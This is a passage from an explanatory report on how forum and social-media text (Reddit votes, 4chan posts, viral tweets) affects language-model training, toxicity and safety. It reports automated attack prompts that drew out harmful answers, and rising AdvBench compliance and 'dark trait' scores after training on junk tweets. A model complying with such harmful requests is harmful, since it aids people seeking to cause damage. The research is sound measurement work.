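Under the timing rule, an excellent answer posted first can never be the preferred one in any pair, because no earlier answer exists for it to outscore. The rule also can't remove herding, in which visible scores influence later voters. A subreddit's share of the data depends on how much usable voting it has, so r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect sources, supplies under 1 per cent of the pairs, while r/AskEngineers supplies 16 per cent. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, the preferred answer isn't necessarily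 the more factual one, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and Western.

This kind of failure can appear when a reward model trained on one community is used to score text from another. A model trained on all 18 subreddits predicted 72 to 73 per cent of the held-out choices, but its creators warn that a model trained only on cooking questions will do poorly on questions about cars. This is a reason to test on each community separately, since a good average can hide a bad result for a small community.

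*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared votes from three sites. The study collected 800,000 pairs of answers from each site, labeled the answer with more net votes as the better one, and trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each set. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model picked the right answer. Guessing would score 50.

| Source of votes | Choices by chatbot users | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench (a mixed test) |
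|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |

Stack Exchange did best on all three tests, and votes on mathematics alone did almost as well as votes from the whole site. Voters may have rewarded care and correctness, which matter on any subject. But human-run sites didn't always do better than algorithm-ranked ones. Quora, a company-run site with a personalised feed, beat volunteer-moderated Reddit at predicting chatbot users' choices but did worse on the other two. The sites also differ in subject and answer length.

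The reward models trained on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange became steadily better at spotting answers with planted errors or missing parts. They showed no such trend on tests of subjective preference. Wang and colleagues suggest this is partly because those tests favour longer and more elaborate answers. Votes on technical questions seem more useful for training a model to recognise correct answers than to predict which answers people like.

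There is no correct answer when people vote on jokes or stories. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes upvotes from r/Jokes and r/WritingPrompts in its preference data. It also includes decisions by individuals, such as those drawn from 23,498 Stack Overflow answers to questions with a bounty, a reward that a user offers for a good answer. A bounty reflects only one person's need, but it is a deliberate decision, and that person has usually read the answers.

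### Removing toxic text

A quality filter doesn't remove abuse. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that toxic documents in two large corpora had higher predicted quality than the rest, largely because books contain careful prose along with swearing and sex. When the researchers filtered the pretraining text for quality, their models answered questions better but also produced more toxic text.

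Developers who want less abuse therefore usually add a toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to measure the effects of this and other choices. They scored each document in C4 for toxicity with Google's Perspective classifier, removed those above a cut-off, and trained a model on the rest. They then trained each model further on specific tasks, so that differences in the results would come from the pretraining text.

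| Text removed from C4 | Share of the text left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |

Strict filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text, but also worse at recognising it and at answering unrelated questions. The models trained without the least toxic documents were the best at recognising toxic text. A developer who wants a model to help moderate a forum may therefore need to train it on the kind of comments that moderators delete.

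The researchers caution that question answering may have suffered simply because less text was left. But their strictest quality filter left only 46 per cent of the text and still raised the average by 0.7 per cent, so the smaller amount of text may not be the cause. Filtering out toxic documents may also remove useful material, such as informal language or subjects that polite text avoids.

A toxicity filter also removes harmless text, and it removes more from some groups than others. Gehman and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective is biased against the writing of African American authors, so filtering with it could leave less of their text in a corpus. A filter would probably also remove a support forum post that quotes insults the poster received. Corpus builders can measure what share of each community's and dialect's text a filter removes, and read a sample of the removed text with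 someone who knows the community.

These experiments are now mostly of historical interest to developers of current models, because the models tested were small and the researchers didn't turn them into assistants. A developer in 2026 cares more about how a model behaves after post-training, and that could change which pretraining text is best.

### The experiment with 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic pretraining text makes a model easier to correct afterwards. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, and the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

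The idea behind the experiment is that a model represents a concept, such as toxicity, roughly as a direction in a space of many dimensions. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

entanglement of concept i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Here v is a direction of length 1, so a value of 0 means the concept is at right angles to all the others, and a value of 1 means it is indistinguishable from one of them. In a tiny artificial network, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added examples. If toxicity works the same way, a model trained on little toxic text will entangle it with other concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity will also push it away from harmless things.

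The 4chan text did seem to give the model a clearer concept of toxicity. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of the model. When 4chan text made up 25 per cent of the training data, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and a few parts became much better detectors than the rest.

To see whether this helped, Li and colleagues tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. These included a prompt asking for respectful text; steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Each model continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective rated the results from 0 to 100. The last column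 shows the error in predicting ordinary web text, and a rise means the correction has damaged the model's general ability.

| Correction | 4chan share | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 0% | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 10% | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 0% | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
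| Weak steering | 10% | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without any correction, the model trained on data that included 4chan was clearly more toxic. After every type of correction, it was less toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. The DPO result is the most useful for developers, because DPO is a common part of post-training and the improvement came with almost no increase in prediction error. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers gave a much smaller benefit, about two points on each test.

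Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean model, so the case for it is weaker than it looks. It is fairer to compare settings that did similar damage, such as medium steering of the 4chan model (prediction error 2.85) and strong steering of the clean model (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean model on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

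Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 per cent on the clean one. With only 200 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

The benefit of steering peaked at 10 per cent 4chan text and shrank beyond that. The best share may differ for larger models or other kinds of text, and Li and colleagues say developers should find it by experiment. Anyone who obtains the model as it was before post-training gets the more toxic version. The tests measured only toxicity. The board is known for extreme politics, and a model could learn to write politely while still greatly overestimating how many people share the views of the board's users.

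The experiment is also weak evidence about engagement ranking, because 4chan has no personalised ranking of that kind. It is better evidence on whether to keep comments that moderators would remove, because 4chan is lightly moderated. Such comments may be useful in small amounts if post-training then teaches the model not to imitate them.

Developers can also keep toxic text and label it. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method that adds a sentence before each pretraining document to label it toxic or non-toxic, then prompts the finished model for non-toxic text. This method lowered the Toxigen score to 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 30.1. On forums, moderators' removals could serve as similar labels, with the advantage of reflecting the community's own standards.

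### Discarding popular short posts

A vote gate uses approval as a sign of quality, but on algorithm-ranked platforms, very high engagement can be a bad sign. Cunningham and colleagues give several examples from Facebook. In 2021 and 2022, between 60 and 80 per cent of the platform's 20 most-viewed posts failed basic checks, for instance because the account was anonymous or had copied the post from elsewhere. In an internal analysis from 2020, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2 per cent with the widest reach.

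Besides setting a minimum popularity, a corpus builder could discard posts that are both very popular and very short. Xing and colleagues found that training on popular short tweets harmed models, which is a direct reason to try this filter. It would remove little text from a complete archive, because very few of the tweets in their collection were highly popular.

The rule makes less sense on a question site, where the most popular short answer, such as "Unplug it first," may be the right one. A fixed ceiling would also mainly affect large communities and famous accounts, whose ordinary posts get hundreds of reactions. Setting the ceiling relative to each community's usual score would help with that. If the filter is working badly, the discarded posts will include many correct, concise answers, which a reader should be able to spot in a sample of a hundred.

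The ceiling also doesn't remove unpopular posts that were written to suit the ranker. If someone writes an outraged post in the hope of going viral and it gets four likes, the post will pass.

### Keeping what opponents agree on

Counting votes ignores who cast them. If one side of a dispute is larger or votes more often, its favourite posts win. Some platforms instead look for posts with approval from people who usually disagree, a method known as bridging. Suppose 1,000 people on the left and 1,000 on the right rate two posts, with these invented results:

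| Post | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Total approvals | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about a politician | 95% | 20% | 1,150 | 20% |
| An explanation of a new tax | 55% | 52% | 1,070 | 52% |

The joke wins on votes, and the explanation wins if each post's score is its approval in the less favourable group.

Community Notes, the system on X that adds corrections to misleading posts, does this without asking anyone about their politics. It estimates people's viewpoints from how they have rated earlier notes, using a model of roughly this form:

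rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for its good ratings and its helpfulness score stays low. To get a high score, a note needs better ratings than the raters' viewpoints would predict. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that people rated such notes as more helpful and that the notes were better at correcting false beliefs, according to Cunningham and colleagues. An internal Facebook study from 2020 similarly found that comments that a politically mixed audience approved of tended to be much better than those with approval from one side. People's language was more helpful and respectful, and they engaged less with bullying.

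This evidence is about what to show readers, so a training experiment would be needed to test whether the same selection improves a model. The larger obstacle is that bridging requires knowing how each person voted, which platforms seldom reveal. X publishes the ratings behind Community Notes, but notes are short corrections and make up a tiny part of what people write on X.

A rougher version is possible with old Reddit data. OpenWebText2's raw files record the submissions that linked to each page, so a researcher could keep only the pages that scored well in both a left-leaning and a right-leaning subreddit. This would exclude many pages that were popular only in r/The_Donald. The rule would have to apply only to political pages, because it would otherwise exclude most pages about topics like knitting, which people rarely post to political subreddits.

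Bridging could also distort a model's picture of public opinion. Posts that both sides like tend to be moderate and polite, so a model trained only on them might underestimate how strongly people disagree about abortion or immigration. Training on viral outrage would cause the opposite error. A corpus builder could reduce the risk from bridging by using it to choose factual explanations and sampling opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, which requires a survey as well as an archive of posts.

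## Compare sources by training models on them

Researchers have two main ways to test how a source of text affects a model. Some pretrain small models and leave one source out, or add one, as in the 4chan experiment. Others continue training a finished model on a small amount of the text they want to test. Most of the evidence on forums comes from the first approach, while the main experiment on viral posts used the second, so their results are hard to compare directly.

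### Leaving forum text out

Longpre and colleagues sorted the sources of The Pile into nine groups. They pretrained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus and nine more, each trained without a different group. They then fine-tuned every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions. The table shows the most relevant groups, with each change measured against the whole-corpus model.

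| Text left out | Share of the corpus | Answering questions | Recognising toxic text | Writing toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Social": Ubuntu chat, Hacker News, emails, subtitles, parliamentary debates | 1.2% | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Stack Exchange, program code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 | −1.5 | −5.2 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −1.3 | −6.2 |
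| General web pages | 26.9% | −4.8 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

The "Social" group contains no Reddit posts or tweets, and much of it isn't from online communities. Stack Exchange makes up only about a quarter of its group by size, so harm from the code in that group could have cancelled out any benefit from Stack Exchange answers. The pages linked from Reddit did matter, but they were mostly written by people other than the users who shared them. These results therefore give little reason to think that forum conversation makes a model better or worse at answering questions, though they can't rule out a modest effect either way.

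The averages also hide large differences between types of question. Leaving out the "Social" group, barely 1 per cent of the text, lowered scores on web questions by 3.7 per cent and raised scores on academic questions by 3.5 per cent. All nine models did worse than the full model on web questions and on common-sense questions. Every source may have helped with those, but the full model, which is used in every comparison, may also have done well on them by chance. Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart.

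Soldaini and colleagues tested how to present Reddit threads to a model while they were building Dolma. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on three versions of the same material:

- Every submission and comment as a separate document.
- Submissions as separate documents, with comments from the same thread joined into a dialogue.
- Each submission joined with all the comments under it.

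Training on the separate documents gave the best results, for example on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible way to continue a short description. Soldaini and colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting they used to join the pieces hurt the results. Their tests didn't measure whether a model had learned how people answer objections, which it might be expected to learn from whole threads. The trial shows that layout alone can change a model's scores. If one model is trained on whole Reddit threads and another on single tweets, some of the difference between them may come from the layout.

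The result also depends on the test, because a source can help a model predict how people write without raising its score on school science questions. When Soldaini and colleagues measured how well models predicted text from hundreds of varied sources, models trained on mixed corpora such as The Pile did better than models trained only on web crawls.

The models from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) may be the most useful resource for studying Reddit's contribution. The paper used 25 training corpora, two of which are a later version of Dolma with and without its Reddit portion. For each corpus, it trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three runs per size. The largest models trained on 100 billion tokens. The paper evaluated every model on the same ten multiple-choice tests of school science, general knowledge and common sense.

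Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can predict which corpus will be best for a larger one. Ranking the corpora with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better corpus at 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of comparisons. The small models were much less reliable on some tests, including SocialIQA, which is about everyday social situations. A pilot study with small models could therefore be a good guide to which corpus is best for science questions but a poor guide to which is best for social understanding.

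Magnusson and colleagues also found that results from repeated runs on the same corpus could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. Reddit supplied only about 3 per cent of the original Dolma's tokens, so removing it could easily change the results by less than that. But they released all the models, so other researchers can run a new test, such as one on social norms, on the versions with and without Reddit without training anything.

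### The experiment with viral tweets

None of these ablations included posts from X or Facebook as a separate source. Xing and colleagues tested tweets by continuing the training of four models that were already assistants: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B. (The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

They drew two sets of posts from a public collection of tweets. The set they called junk had posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes in total. The control set had posts over 100 tokens long with no reactions. They found 1.22 million tokens of control text and sampled the same amount of junk. They trained each model on its set for three passes, then on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers. They gave the original models the same instruction training, so that it wouldn't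 explain any difference in the results.

Each set of tweets is tiny for continual pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated six open models, several of them from the Llama family, with 6 to 40 billion tokens of educational web pages, roughly 5,000 to 33,000 times as much text as either set. A real update would probably also mix tweets with many other sources, so the experiment resembles a short, concentrated dose of tweets.

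The control posts are also a poor stand-in for thoughtful essays. For most of the period, ordinary accounts could post at most 280 characters, or about 70 tokens of plain English. To exceed 100 tokens, a tweet usually needs text that splits into many tokens, such as links, hashtags or a long list of usernames. Exact duplicates made up 14.1 per cent of the control set and 5.1 per cent of the junk set, so some of the control text may have been spam.

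Some of the published numbers don't fit together either. The junk posts had under 30 tokens each, so 1.22 million tokens of junk would require more than 40,000 posts. But Xing and colleagues describe a pool of a million tweets in which 2.84 per cent had more than 500 reactions, which is only about 28,400 posts of any length. The pool was probably larger than they describe. This doesn't undermine the results, but anyone repeating the experiment would need the correct figure.

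The next table shows the main results, with scores out of 100. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the models answered after a prompt to reason step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, here about 4,000 tokens.

| Model | ARC: original | ARC: control | ARC: junk | RULER: original | RULER: control | RULER: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
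| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.1 | 88.0 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 92.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.3 | 38.1 | 31.4 | 76.8 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.9 | 90.3 | 86.4 | 95.0 | 94.1 | 93.3 |

Training on the junk posts lowered every model's scores relative to the control posts, but by very different amounts. Llama 3 8B lost 14.9 points on ARC-Challenge and 18.7 on RULER, while Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four, lost 3.9 and 0.8. The study's best-known figures come from Llama 3 8B, the most sensitive model overall, so they are a poor guide to how a typical model would respond. As of late 2026, developers have moved on to much newer models.

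Qwen3 4B also had one puzzling result on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions that it answered without writing out its reasoning. It scored 75.0 after training on the control posts, 51.7 after training on the junk, and 77.2 after training on a mixture of 80 per cent junk and 20 per cent control posts. Replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts seems unlikely to have caused a 25.5-point difference, so the pure-junk run may have gone wrong.

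Xing and colleagues summarise the results with Hedges' g, which divides the average gap between the junk and control groups by the spread of scores within the groups. They report values above 0.3 for reasoning and for long texts, which counts as at least a small effect. The raw scores are more informative, because the study used only four very different models and much of the spread reflects how good each one was to begin with.

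Llama 3 70B also did worse after training on junk. Its score on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7, similar to the 8B version's drop from 47.5 to 41.6. But the 70B experiment had no control group, so some of the larger model's drop may have come from the extra training itself.

### More junk did more damage, but not steadily

Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of the two sets. The last column shows results on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. GPT-4o rated how far the model complied with them, so a higher score is worse.

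| Junk in the mixture | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

At 20 per cent junk, the model was almost indistinguishable from the one trained only on control posts. Most of the damage to reasoning came above 50 per cent, while the safety score got much worse somewhere between 20 and 50 per cent and then stayed about the same. On this evidence, a developer would have little reason to worry if viral posts made up a few per cent of an update, but much more reason if they made up almost all of it.

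In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by content instead, putting sensational claims, clickbait and empty posts in the junk set. Pure junk of this kind lowered Llama 3 8B's ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7 and its RULER score from 93.8 to 86.2. When better tweets made up 20 per cent of the mix, the scores were 77.6 and 92.9, so the damage almost disappeared.

The study's abstract also highlights an increase in "dark traits", such as psychopathy. Xing and colleagues measured these with a multiple-choice questionnaire about how to act in various situations. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 before the experiment, 39.7 after the control posts and 75.7 after the junk. In the other three models, the difference between junk and control was less than 8 points. The control posts were long, ignored tweets, and they still raised Llama's score considerably, so the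 test may be detecting a general disruption of the model's answers as well as any trait.

### Separating length from popularity

Xing and colleagues tested post length and popularity separately on Llama 3 8B, because short, popular posts differ from long, ignored ones in both. Each cell gives the model's score after training on the control posts, then its score after training on the junk posts.

| What differed between the sets | ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
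|---|---|---|---|
| Length: over 100 tokens or under 30 | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |
| Popularity: no reactions or over 500 | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
| Both | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |

Popularity had a larger effect on reasoning, while length had a larger effect on handling long texts and on safety. The two effects were not additive. Training on short posts lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.0 points, training on popular posts of any length lowered it by 16.6, and training on posts that were both short and popular lowered it by 14.9.

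It isn't clear what makes popular posts harmful. On average, the junk posts were angrier, more negative and more toxic than the control posts, though both sets had low toxicity scores (0.052 against 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their vocabulary was about as varied and they contained fewer duplicates, so neither repetitive wording nor duplication explains the result. Popular accounts may also write about different subjects, but Xing and colleagues couldn't test this because they didn't match the sets by subject or author.

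They also did not train models on the two missing combinations, which are short posts that nobody reacted to and long posts that went viral. Training on all four would let researchers check whether popularity has the same effect in short posts as in long ones.

### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

Much of the fall on ARC-Challenge happened because Llama 3 8B stopped writing out its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sorted the wrong answers by type. After training on short popular posts, the model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and it gave no reasoning in about 375 of those. After training on short posts not selected for popularity, it got 402 wrong and gave no reasoning in only about 120. Training on the short popular posts lowered the original model's score by 20.0 points when it was prompted to reason, but by only 5.9 points when it wasn't.

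A model that has learned to give short answers should be easier to repair than one that has lost knowledge. Xing and colleagues tried several repairs. Having the model criticise and revise its own answers made it reason more often but didn't make it more accurate. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out factual and logical mistakes, so the improvement doesn't show that the model's own knowledge was intact.

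They also tried to repair the damaged model with more training. Increasing the Alpaca examples from 5,000 to 50,000, which is 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, helped most. The best repaired models narrowed the gap with the original from about 20 points to 17.3 on ARC-Challenge, from about 23 to 9 on RULER and from about 27 to 17.4 on AdvBench. Further training on ordinary web text or control tweets helped less.

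Xing and colleagues conclude that the damage is deeply internalised, but that may be too strong. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and seldom set out their reasoning, so training on them is unlikely to fix a model that skips its reasoning. A better test would use worked solutions, or the much more extensive post-training that developers give their own models. The experiment does show that a modest amount of general instruction training isn't enough to repair the damage.

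The learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the model, also made a large difference. With the usual setting, Llama 3 8B scored 71.0 on RULER after the junk. With a rate ten times lower, it scored 87.6 after the junk and 91.9 after the control posts. With a rate ten times higher, training on either set of tweets badly damaged the model, which scored 11.6 after the junk and 40.3 after the control posts.

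The drawback of a low learning rate is that the model also learned less from the tweets. On ARC-Challenge without reasoning, the gap between junk and control shrank only from 4.6 to 4.1 points, although both models now scored close to the original or above it. The number of passes mattered much less. After a single pass, the RULER scores were already 72.3 for junk and 91.7 for control, so repetition doesn't explain the damage.

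### How much of the damage came from viral posts

Comparing junk with the control posts exaggerates what a developer would gain by avoiding viral tweets, because nobody would build a corpus from long tweets that everyone ignored. Xing and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on two more realistic alternatives of the same size: ordinary web pages from C4 and a random sample of tweets. With these, the total fall can be split into three steps:

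total fall = (original − C4) + (C4 − random tweets) + (random tweets − junk)

The first step is the cost of further training on ordinary text. The second is the cost of using tweets instead of web pages, and the third is the cost of choosing short, popular tweets instead of random ones. For ARC-Challenge with reasoning, the scores were 77.2 for the original model, 66.6 after C4, 66.8 after random tweets and 57.2 after junk:

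20.0 = 10.6 − 0.2 + 9.6

About half of the fall came from further training itself and half from selecting short, popular posts. Using tweets instead of web pages made no measurable difference. For RULER, the scores were 93.9, 90.3, 76.4 and 71.0:

22.9 = 3.6 + 13.9 + 5.4

Here most of the damage came from using tweets at all, and less than a quarter came from selecting short, popular ones. The same calculation works for all six tests that Xing and colleagues ran on these models. In the table, positive numbers mean the model got worse, including on the two safety tests, AdvBench and HH-RLHF.

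| Test | Total damage | Further training | Tweets instead of web pages | Short, popular tweets instead of random ones | Share from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | 20.0 | 10.6 | −0.2 | 9.6 | 48% |
| ARC-Challenge, without reasoning | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 12% |
| ARC-Easy | 7.5 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 23% |
| RULER | 22.9 | 3.6 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | 13.6 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 22% |
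| AdvBench | 27.4 | 13.8 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 21% |

The reasoning score in the study's abstract comes from the test where selecting viral posts mattered most. On the other five tests, that selection accounted for between an eighth and a quarter of the damage. Several of those differences are also small enough to be due to chance. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 points, even before allowing for differences between training runs.

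The middle step is probably largely due to length. Web pages are much longer than tweets, and RULER tests models on long texts. After training on long tweets in the length experiment, the model scored 90.1 on RULER, almost the same as after C4. If length does explain much of the step, the main lesson for a developer is to avoid updating a model only on very short documents, popular or not. Short forum comments might do similar damage.

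The last step on ARC-Challenge, by contrast, seems to come from popularity. Short tweets alone gave a score of 65.2, close to the 66.8 for random tweets, while popular tweets alone gave 54.1. Popular tweets weren't worse for the model on everything, since on AdvBench they alone gave a risk of 71.2, lower than the 83.1 for random tweets.

This split is only a way of accounting for the scores, and it depends on using C4 as the ordinary text. A different sample of web pages could change the size of the first two steps. Training on the long, ignored tweets lowered scores on ARC-Challenge with reasoning less than training on C4 did (72.1 against 66.6), although few people would call the tweets better text.

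Xing and colleagues' own revision is the closest thing to a repeat of the experiment. In the version they submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference, control posts could have up to 500 reactions. The model in that version scored 74.9 on ARC-Challenge with reasoning after training on control posts, 17.7 points higher than after training on junk. With the stricter rule in the current version, the gap is 14.9 points. Both versions report 1.22 million tokens of available control text, although the stricter rule should have left less, so the published description may be missing a detail.

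The revision also calls the work a pilot study on Twitter and its evidence initial, whereas the earlier version said the experiments had validated the hypothesis. The newer wording fits the evidence better. No independent group seems to have published a replication yet. A replication with several runs per condition would add more than another test on the same trained models.

### Why likes do not isolate the ranking algorithm

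The experiment tested popularity, which is an unreliable sign of what the ranker promoted. A post's reactions depend on how many people see it and how many of them respond:

reactions = viewers × share of viewers who react

The ranker affects how many reactions a post gets, but so do the author's following, reposts, news coverage and the time of day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400,000 people see a footballer's post because they follow him or her, and 0.2 per cent of them react. The post gets 800 reactions without the ranker. A stranger's joke that the ranker shows to 20,000 people also gets 800 reactions if 4 per cent of them react. Both posts would count as junk in the experiment if they were short enough. If the ranker showed another post to 20,000 people and only 1 per cent reacted, it would get 200 reactions, too few to count as junk, even though the ranker had promoted it.

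Some posts would be more popular than others even on a platform without a ranking algorithm. If short, popular posts harm a model, they might do so whether they came from Twitter, Mastodon or the top of a subreddit, although Xing and colleagues tested only Twitter posts.

### A fairer test

To test the ranker itself, researchers could train models on paired ranked and chronological feeds, like those that Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues recorded. At 30 to 40 tokens per post, Gauthier and colleagues' 268,532 posts from each type of feed come to roughly 8 to 11 million tokens, though many users would have seen the same posts. That might leave enough text after matching for an experiment on the scale of Xing and colleagues'. Under X's developer rules, researchers would probably need the company's permission to train on its posts.

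The experiment could have five groups, each with the same number of tokens:

| Group | Training text |
|---|---|
| Ranked | Posts that only the ranked feed showed |
| Chronological | Posts that only the chronological feed showed |
| Moderated forum | Comments that volunteer moderators left up |
| Forum before moderation | Comments from the same threads, including those that moderators later removed |
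| Web pages | A random sample of ordinary web text |

The difference between the two feed groups would measure the effect of the ranker's choices. The difference between the two forum groups would measure the effect of removing comments. Researchers should choose a strict community, such as r/AskHistorians, because a typical subreddit would be almost identical with and without the removed comments. Comparing the moderated forum with either feed would show which text was better for the model, but not why. Training on the web pages would show how much damage came from further training alone.

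The procedure would be as follows:

1. Record both feeds for the same users over several weeks, and save forum comments from the same weeks twice, once as they appear and once after a month.
2. Pair each post from the ranked feed with one from the chronological feed that has the same author, a similar subject and length, and a nearby date.
3. Find forum comments that match the pairs on subject, length and date. Few people will have accounts on both sites that researchers can link, so matching by author will usually be impossible.
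4. Remove usernames, links and scores, and present each post or comment as a separate document.
5. Train the same model on each group with the same settings, then give every version the same post-training and the same tests.

Matching can remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure, because rankers select authors and subjects as well as individual posts. Matching by author would hide, for example, how rarely Twitter's ranked feed showed posts from Reuters. If the ranker favours short posts, matching by length would hide that too.

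Researchers should therefore also train models on unmatched samples from the two feeds. If the ranked posts do more damage than the chronological ones only when the samples are unmatched, the ranker would be affecting the model through its choice of authors, subjects or lengths. A developer could fix the problem by balancing those. If the matched ranked posts also do more damage, something else about the posts would be responsible, such as their tone.

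Even this experiment would miss the ranker's long-term effects on what people write and whom they follow, because both feeds share them.

The experiment would also need repeated runs. A real ranked feed contains many ordinary posts, so its effect will probably be much smaller than the effect of pure junk, perhaps a point or two. Suppose scores on a test vary between runs with an SD of 1 point, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 2 points at the usual 5 per cent significance level. By the normal approximation, the number of runs they need in each group is:

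runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference² = 2 × 7.84 × 1 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.9

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. The result rounds up to four runs per group, but the approximation assumes that researchers know the SD. If they have to estimate it from the same few runs, the chance of detection is only about 65 per cent with four runs, 79 per cent with five and 88 per cent with six, so six would be a sensible minimum.

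The number of runs needed depends heavily on the SD. With an SD of 2 points, which Magnusson and colleagues found for some corpora, the formula gives 16 runs per group. Detecting a difference of 1 point with an SD of 1 would also take 16. Results may vary less with continual pretraining than with training from scratch, so a short pilot with several runs on the same text would show which SD to plan for. Each run should use a fresh sample of posts as well as a new training order. Otherwise, the results would apply only to one sample of each feed.

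Thirty short training runs, six for each of the five groups, would cost less than collecting the posts. A common estimate of the number of operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × tokens. By that estimate, three passes through 1.22 million tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 chip running at a typical speed could do that many in less than ten minutes, though in practice several chips would have to share the job to fit the model in memory. Training one of the 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens took over 3,000 times as many operations.

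With five groups and several tests, some differences will look significant by chance. Before they start, researchers should name one main test and one main comparison, which should be between the matched ranked and chronological posts. They should also publish the trained models so others can test them for distorted norms without repeating the training.

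## Test a model for political lean and distorted norms

A model trained on community text could pick up the writers' politics, their beliefs about what other people think, or both. Researchers measure political lean by looking at which positions a model takes on issues such as taxes and immigration. They check for distorted norms by asking the model what share of a population holds a position and comparing its answer with a survey. Most research linking training text to a model's politics has measured only political lean.

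### How researchers measure lean

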